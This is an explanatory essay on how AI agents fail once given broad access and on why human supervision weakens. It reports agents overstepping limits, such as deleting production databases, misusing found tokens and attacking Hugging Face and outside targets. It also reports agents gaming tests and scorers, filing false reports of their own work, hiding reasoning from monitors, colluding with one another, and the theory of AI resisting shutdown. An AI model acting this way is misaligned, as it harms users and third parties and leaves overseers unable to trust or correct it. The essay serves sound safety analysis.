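In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes losing the website behind his online courses on February 26. He had let a coding agent, Claude Code, run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a file listing what it has built, but Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing site and started to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

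While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform files to his new computer. The agent unpacked them and, without his noticing, replaced the current list with one that included the live site. It then reported that it could not finish the job with its current approach and would use Terraform's "destroy" command instead. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network around it and the automatic backups.

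Grigorev was watching and let the command run, though he could have stopped it. He could not undo the deletion himself, and he got the data back 24 hours later only because Amazon, which hosted the site, found a backup that was not visible in his account. He blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep his new project separate from the course site, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

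The second accident happened on April 24 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database with one command to Railway, the company that hosted it. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, more than the work required, so Railway's servers accepted the command.

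Railway's website would have given a person 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the interface that other programs use deleted the data immediately. Reversibility can therefore depend on how an action is carried out as well as on the action itself. Railway later added the 48-hour delay to the programs' interface and recovered the data. In the meantime, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that customers had lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

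PocketOS had not asked its agent to delete anything, but the token allowed it to. Some more capable agents have broken through technical barriers, but the agents in these two accidents did not have to.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of what agents do with broad access. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, a lasting memory and messaging services.

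Each agent had its own virtual machine, 20 gigabytes of storage and accounts for email and Discord, a chat service. It could run any command on its machine, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and was supposed to be in charge of it. The machines were separate from the researchers' personal computers, which limited what the agents could damage.

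The study describes eleven main cases, and in many of them an agent obeyed someone who was not its owner. Ash gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine. Jarvis refused to give a researcher a Social Security number from its owner's email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number and bank details included. Ash also recognised an impostor who took its owner's display name in a channel where they had already spoken. When the same person opened a new private channel under that name, Ash accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access.

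Some of the damage was out of proportion to the request. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's encouragement it wiped its entire email set-up, which its owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. In another case, Ash published researchers' names without their consent, and one of them demanded bigger and bigger amends until Ash agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other users.

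Other agents used up resources without limit. Two agents told to reply to each other did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two programs that would run forever and reported that it had finished. Another agent's email server stopped working after a researcher sent it ten attachments of about 10 megabytes each.

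The harm could also spread. A researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. New rules in the document led Ash to remove people from the chat server and try to make other agents shut down, and Ash shared the document with another agent without being asked. In a later test, an impostor got Ash to email a false accusation about a named person to its whole contact list. Two of the eleven cases were of a different kind. In one, Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects stopped midway with an error from the model's provider. In the other, Doug taught Mira to download research papers.

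The agents also resisted many attacks. One ignored commands hidden in encoded text and in an image, and more than 14 variations on fake administrator messages. Agents refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored emails directly.

Doug and Mira, two agents on the same model, are a small example of how copies share errors. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents were right to disbelieve him, but they checked by asking the person on the Discord account if they were the real owner. If the account had been stolen, the thief could have said yes. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further reassurance. But in another test, Doug refused a request to move a file and Mira accepted it, so agents on the same model don't always make the same decision.

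Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the "self-model" needed to recognise reliably when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. They rate the agents' understanding at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, which is enough to carry out well-defined subtasks, but in their judgement the agents took actions suited to level 4. An agent at level 3 would notice that a task was beyond its competence and hand over to a person.

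The evidence for this judgment is mixed, because the agents had some ability to recognise problems but did not use it dependably. They often asked people for instructions, even after being told to work independently, and Mira asked her owner how to handle requests for files. Ash asked for confirmation before wiping its email, but it asked the person who wanted the secret deleted rather than its owner. When a researcher asked what would happen if it monitored ten files in the same way, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop, yet it left the first two programs running.

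The study doesn't show how often such failures happen. The researchers were trying to cause them, recorded only some of their unsuccessful attempts and did not calculate failure rates. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling software often failed. Agents that ran unattended might have done better or worse.

### How agents come to be trusted with more

An agent's responsibility usually grows in small steps, each of which looks reasonable. Zheng and colleagues describe a careful version of this process, in which a company first lets a system give advice, and lets it act only after gaining confidence in it and improving the company's means of undoing mistakes. The company can also reduce the system's responsibility if conditions change.

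A good record can be misleading if it comes from easier or safer work. An agent that has answered 10,000 questions about a database has shown that it can read the data well, but not what it will do when it can delete the database.

The cost of review also gives a company a reason to stop supervising a more reliable agent. Suppose that checking one of the refund agent's actions takes three minutes and costs $2. With the first agent, the company spends $2,000 a month on review and avoids $4,500 in losses, so it keeps the reviewer. Reviewing the more reliable successor would still cost $2,000 but avoid only $900 in losses, so the company saves money by dismissing the reviewer. When it later gives the successor the bigger job, review would cost $20,000 a month and avoid $90,000 in losses. Review is worth paying for again, but by then the company is used to working without it and would have to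 hire ten times as much help as before.

Competition can keep a company from restoring review once it has dropped it. A rival that skips review can charge less or release its product sooner, and others may feel they have to do the same. Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, though he had just lost his own database and had reason to blame others as well as himself.

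AI developers have delegated much of their own work to their models. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervise that work. Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. They measure how much work the company delegates, but not what permissions Claude has while doing it.

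### Can narrow permissions cap the loss?

Autonomy seems to matter little as long as permissions are narrow. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that reads new legislation day and night and posts summaries for staff. It can run almost unsupervised because it can't change any official record. A wrong summary does little harm unless someone acts on it.

This is a strong argument, and it doesn't require the owner to predict how the agent will fail. But the limit has to cover every route to the same result. Ash lacked a tool for deleting one email but could still wipe the whole account. Grigorev's agent got stuck deleting items individually and turned to a command that deleted everything. In both cases, the narrower method was missing or had stalled, and the agent had permission to use a much more destructive one. Grigorev has since argued, in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*,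 that setting boundaries on access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

Some limits reduce the damage from a mistake without taking any useful task away from the agent. Railway's 48-hour delay inconveniences only people who need data deleted immediately. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform can't delete and restores a copy of the database every night to check that it works. A payment limit can also leave most of the work to the agent. If 90% of refunds are under $50, a company can let its agent pay those alone and have people handle the rest.

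Other limits remove much of the benefit. Grigorev also stopped letting agents run any Terraform commands. The agent can prepare a plan, but he reads it and runs each command himself, so he again does part of the work he had delegated. Safin and Balta accept that an agent with too little access has almost no practical value. They sketch the balance between access and autonomy as a set of curves, without numbers.

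Narrow permissions work best when an agent's useful actions are mostly different from its dangerous ones. An agent that repairs live databases needs permission to change them, which also lets it damage them. Its owner can require a person to approve each change, but this again takes up a reviewer's time, and the reviewer may eventually approve changes without reading them.

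## How greater capability changes the ways a system fails

When an owner can't narrow an agent's permissions without making the agent useless, safety depends on how the agent uses them. A more capable agent usually makes fewer mistakes with the same permissions, but it can also do harmful things that a weaker agent could not.

### Why a more capable agent can be safer

If a manager tells an agent to "clear out the old customer files", a weak agent might delete everything more than a year old, including records the company must keep by law. A more capable agent might recognise that the manager didn't mean those records, archive the rest instead of deleting them, and ask about unclear cases. It would also be more likely to notice and restore a file it had deleted by mistake, just as the newer model in METR's early tests recovered from its mistakes better than the older one.

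Some evidence from recent models supports this. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behavior (behavior that developers or users did not intend). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about one flag in 1,600 tasks and one in 740. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to lose data, make unauthorized transactions or get around controls in realistic workplace tests.

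These results don't isolate the effect of capability, because OpenAI had also changed Astra's training data and how it graded the model during training. It made those changes to improve alignment, or how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. Not every measure improved, and Socket notes that flags for searching for credentials rose.

### More ways to meet a target

A system engages in **specification gaming** when it meets its stated target in a way that the people who set the target did not want. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a review of 40 tests of agent safety, describes agents that follow the literal wording of a request but violate its intent or unstated limits. Agents have more opportunity to do this than chatbots because they can discover shortcuts by taking many actions and seeing the results.

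Anadolu, a Turkish news agency, reports that an Australian man used an AI agent to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent reportedly hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the gym allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move its user up the waiting list. Anadolu gives the story second-hand, without the agent's instructions or logs, so the details may be wrong. To see how the problem arises, we can suppose that the user asked only for a place in the class and that the agent had three ways to get one. The chances below are invented.

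| Route | Chance of getting a place | Would the gym allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for someone to cancel | 20% | Yes |
| Book before the gym opens bookings | 70% | No |
| Cancel another customer's reservation | 95% | No |

A weak agent trying to get a user into a full class can only wait for a place to open, so it succeeds 20% of the time. A stronger agent with the same target finds three ways to get a place and picks the one most likely to work, which is taking another customer's reservation. It succeeds 95% of the time. Anyone who measures only how often the user gets into the class will conclude that the stronger agent is nearly five times as good. That measure leaves out the harm to the other customer, who never agreed to the risk and may not know why the reservation disappeared.

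If the user forbade the agent to cancel other people's reservations, it would then book too early, because that is the next most likely method to work. Each rule blocks only the methods its author thought of, and a more capable agent is more likely to find others. The user could instead tell the agent to do nothing the gym would object to. The agent would then have to work out what that includes, which more capable agents do better.

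However, an agent can understand a limit and still break it. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leading models sometimes recognised that they were breaking a constraint and went ahead anyway. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in hacking tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). By AISI's definition, a model cheats when it pursues its goal through a step that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Sol, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, tried this in 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

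### Steps that help with almost any goal

Someone who wants to open a restaurant and someone who wants to sail around the world would both benefit from more money. Philosophers call goals like getting money instrumental, because people pursue them for the sake of something else. Omohundro (2008) applied the idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives*, using the example of a chess-playing robot.

A robot whose goal is to win at chess can't win if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist being turned off. More computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire computers, including other people's. It also has a reason to stop its owners from giving it a new goal, because it will win fewer games if it no longer tries to win. None of this requires malice or a fear of death, and Omohundro expected the same tendencies in any sufficiently advanced system that pursues a goal,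 unless its designers counteract them.

A system's reason to avoid being turned off matters only if the system is able to plan around the off switch. An ordinary chess program would win more games if nobody could turn it off, but it considers only moves on the board and can't take any other action.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of this argument. It describes an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always acts to get the most reward over time. Its theorem compares how many ways of assigning the rewards would make each action the best.

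Suppose an agent can either switch off, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. It remains in its final state forever, so only the reward there matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. The switched-off state gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is the better choice in the other 18, or 75%. If staying on led to 99 possible final states, the figure would be 99%.

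The general theorem applies when one action leaves the agent able to reach a copy of everything it could reach through a second action, and perhaps more. For any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements then favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent that can still reach many states has more power than one that has switched off.

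The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and always finds the best course of action, which no trained model does. The percentages also depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treat the three states in the example as one state called "still running", staying on is best under only half of the assignments.

A larger problem is that developers don't assign rewards at random, and can look for the one assignment in a hundred that makes an agent switch off when asked. A reward used in training also doesn't automatically become the model's goal. Training strengthens behavior that earned reward in the situations it covered, but the model may behave differently in new ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption that the agent finds the best course of action, but it still counted across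 possible goals, so its result doesn't show which goals a particular model has learned.

### Work that is harder to check

A more capable system can also do work that fewer people can check. A manager can see that an agent has misspelled a customer's name but may not be able to follow its proof or its changes to a complicated program. Developers partly deal with this by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this only works if the model writes down the reasoning that determines what it does.

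Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning than its predecessor, Sol. Transformer reports that AISI found Astra could solve maths problems without writing any reasoning, including problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, and that it outperformed Sol at this by an order of magnitude. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

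Those two findings are hard to separate. If both models misbehaved equally often, but a monitor caught 90% of Sol's violations and 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags without being any safer. Nobody has shown that this explains the simulation results, but the number of flags alone can't rule it out. Tests of the monitors can also mislead. In November 2026, AISI published a case study in which a single component of such a test could undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

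### Wrong goals or a hot mess

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing one goal, like the system Omohundro described, or by behaving erratically.

To see the difference, imagine two agents that should each pay a supplier $100. One pays $110 every time. The other pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half. Both are always wrong by $10. The agent that overpays is consistent, as it would be if it were pursuing the wrong goal, while the other is right on average but unpredictable. Statisticians separate these kinds of error with the formula

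average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average payment and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the payments spread around their own average. The average squared error is 100 for both agents, but it comes entirely from bias for the consistent agent and entirely from variance for the erratic one. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance the **error-incoherence**, which is 0 for the consistent agent and 1 for the erratic one.

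They applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family from China. The models answered science and general knowledge questions, repaired software, and responded to questions about safety, usually repeating each task at least 30 times. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, whereas Omohundro's argument might lead us to expect consistent resistance.

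Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because hard questions take longer and produce more varied mistakes, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

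A system can become more incoherent while making fewer errors. If bias² falls from 60 to 5 and variance falls from 40 to 15, total error drops from 100 to 20, but incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 40% to 75%. Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

That conclusion may not hold where training rewards the wrong thing. The tasks all had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the models' training had not done this in any meaningful way. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors disappear. A very capable version of the gym agent would then make no random mistakes, but it would cancel someone's reservation every time.

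An agent's results can also vary widely while its goal stays the same, for example if it tries a different trick each time to fool a scorer. And an erratic agent can still be unsafe. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, but they note that this is impractical for agents whose actions change the world. For example, an agent can't average several attempts at a payment once the money has been sent.

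### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

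OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, which made the task impossible for many agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking switched off.

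OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared internal system. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which reached private databases and code at Hugging Face. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

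The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden strings without breaking into the programs. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and reject any string they had obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have received a perfect score just by submitting the strings.

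Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
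| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to assign these labels and analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had little time to check the labels, and they caught Sol making errors. They also couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them about an incident in which copies of it took part. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' own actions. The false records they found were small tests, but more sophisticated falsification would have been harder to detect.

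Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this an improper way to manipulate someone into giving access. But these concerns rarely stopped the agents. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

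The attack supports only part of Omohundro's argument. Two-thirds of the sampled agents wanted infrastructure or credentials that could help with many tasks, as he would predict. But agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their scores, so that others could learn from the results. One agent that had a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing. Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose, but their behavior is still very different from that of a chess robot that protects itself to win.

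The "hot mess" description doesn't fit well either. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards a shared aim, divided the labour and passed on what they learned. Their plan was still poor because it rested on a false belief, and many of the agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help. Agents can therefore pursue a goal persistently while being badly wrong about how to achieve it.

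It is also unclear how the agents came to behave this way. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover training. Before the investigators published their report, METR called for broader inquiries that would examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

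### AISI's 122 runs and other incidents

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's testing systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the problem to an evaluation that gave seven models hacking challenges on simulated networks. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
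|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

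Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, but this is not a good estimate of how often it would do so again. A single agent took most of those actions in one sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that this agent had left behind.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents didn't need to escape from anything. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but, as OpenAI points out, didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some went beyond their task even when they had everything they needed to solve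 it properly. AISI does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. The same access that did little harm when weaker agents had it became dangerous with more capable ones.

Other organisations reported incidents that summer. According to Anadolu, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests after the attack on Hugging Face and disclosed that Claude models had escaped their testing environments three times. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during an evaluation by the testing firm Irregular.

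Some incidents began outside hacking tests. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* describes an experimental OpenAI agent that was pursuing an apparently harmless research objective during internal training. When it ran into an obstacle at an Australian government health statistics service, it exploited a vulnerability to continue. OpenAI later apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it handled the notification. The company has also acknowledged 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside websites, as unlisted links, during research and evaluation.

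The Australian case is useful evidence because an ordinary obstacle was enough to lead the agent across a security boundary. However, TechRadar's brief account omits the agent's instructions and the number of similar training runs that went as intended.

### Is Astra safer than Sol?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would cheat on a very hard task. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a second hidden string that a model could reach only by going outside its task. Sol tried to reach this string in 48.2% of cases when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the technology company noze.

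A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the test is contrived and probably easy to recognise. In at least half of the cases, Astra wrote about how OpenAI would grade it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI accepts in Astra's system card, which reports its safety tests, that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

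AISI got the opposite result in a simulation with Astra's filters switched off. It looked for unrequested supply-chain attacks, which target software or suppliers that others rely on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, and Sol in 6.3%. Socket reports that in independent evaluations described in the system card, Astra also created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission but continued without receiving it.

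The figures for completed attacks depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. If both models started an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol completed about a fifth of its attempts and Astra nearly all of them, the results would look much like AISI's. Astra would then be no more inclined to attack than Sol, only better at it, though the extra skill would still increase the harm from real attacks.

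Astra can therefore behave better on everyday coding tasks and still do more harm when it has a difficult hacking task and no filters. Safety tests often disagree in this way. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Four benchmarks are too few to rule out moderate agreement, but a good score on one of them is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

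### What the incidents imply for ordinary use

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents worked under conditions that made trouble more likely. Testers switched off filters that the public can't, and they set tasks that rewarded hacking. Some tasks were impossible or had misleading instructions. The incidents also attracted attention that thousands of uneventful runs did not.

However, some of these conditions are common outside laboratories. People give agents impossible tasks without realising it, such as booking a place in a full class, and leave out rules that seem too obvious to mention. Many ordinary agents also have internet access, and their owners may watch them less closely than AISI watches its tests.

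John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that the agents had an alignment problem but cautioned against treating every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI". He does not think AI has rapidly become too capable for people to control. He is also suspicious of how AI companies present these incidents, because OpenAI and others benefit when people believe their systems are powerful. Such publicity can attract investment and may lead to regulation that puts the largest companies at the centre of oversight.

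Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard Kennedy School, takes the incidents more seriously. He told Anadolu that some people first suspected the Hugging Face attack was a marketing gimmick, but that similar behavior had since appeared in other tests, including AISI's. He doesn't think the agents are trying to be malicious, and compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

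Schneier has the better argument about publicity. AISI doesn't sell AI models, and its report describes its own mistakes as well as the agents' behavior. But Thickstun's caution about "rogue AI" fits the evidence, because the agents were mostly trying to complete tasks people had given them. This is only partly reassuring, since people intend to give agents many more tasks.

Nobody yet knows how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. AISI says it can't estimate this from its own incident. The closest thing to a rate comes from OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, which cover only one company's work. Astra produced about one severe flag per 1,600 tasks. If a company ran a million such tasks a day, Astra would produce more than 600 severe flags, compared with more than 1,300 for Sol. That would be a clear improvement, but someone would still have to investigate hundreds of flags every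 day.

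## Why human supervision weakens as systems improve

If a model produced a tenth as many severe flags as Astra, people would have less to investigate, but they would also see fewer real failures and so get less practice at recognising them. Psychologists who study industrial automation have worried about this for more than forty years.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both tasks are harder than they sound.

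Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has only watched for years may have become a novice, and has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The knowledge needed to diagnose faults also fades. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

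An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to respond to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge concluded from earlier experiments that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

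Speed makes checking harder still. If people give a computer a job because it decides faster and considers more information than they can, they can't check its decisions as it makes them. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to check each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would then take 3 hours 20 minutes. The reviewer can slow the agent down, check only a sample, or approve actions without reading them.

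Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need anyone to step in.

### How a better system can let as many errors through

Suppose a company replaces an agent with one that makes a tenth as many errors, and the reviewer gradually stops paying attention.

| Agent | Actions | Wrong actions | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
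|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Ten times as reliable | 10,000 | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The company has a much better agent but suffers just as many errors. For other cases, let c₁ be the old catch rate, c₂ the new one, and k the factor by which the error rate has fallen. The same number of errors gets through when

1 − c₂ = k × (1 − c₁)

If the reviewer used to catch 90% of errors and the new agent makes half as many, more errors get past review than before once the catch rate falls below 80%. If the new agent makes a fifth as many, the threshold is 50%. The better the reviewer was to begin with, the less their attention can slip before the improvement is lost. If the reviewer used to catch 99%, the catch rate can fall only to 90% before it cancels out even a tenfold reduction in the agent's errors.

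A reviewer who checks 200 actions a day would come across about two errors a day from the original agent but only one a week from its replacement. Most days would then look the same whether or not the reviewer was reading carefully. A missed error may not be discovered for months, if ever, so the reviewer has little reason to think anything has changed.

None of this makes the decline inevitable. If the new agent's reviewer still caught half of its errors, only five would get through instead of ten. Whether a system's improvement outweighs the loss of attention depends on how reviewers behave in practice.

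### What happens to attention in experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. The share it missed stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

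After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching what it missed, which Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency. A system that behaves consistently seems to give people less reason to keep checking it, even if it isn't especially reliable.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the automated routine was. They evidently could see the malfunctions but missed them when other work competed for their attention. This qualifies Bainbridge's pessimism about human monitoring, although half-hour sessions can't show what happens over a full shift. It is also a concern for supervising AI agents, because people usually delegate work to an agent so they can do something else.

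Human-factors researchers have since pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes with worse. On average, more automation went with better routine performance (0.51) but worse performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also tended to get worse (−0.29).

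The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also chose or carried out an action. Their average rank correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. People seem to stay better prepared if they have to choose the action themselves. But there were few experiments, most of the 18 used students, and a rank correlation doesn't measure how much worse people became.

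Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Results also vary within a single field. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings from earlier research on partially automated cars. For example, some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, but the literature was inconsistent.

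According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also reports that training and instructions don't prevent **automation bias**, in which people follow a computer's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no warning. This bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

### The 2018 Uber crash

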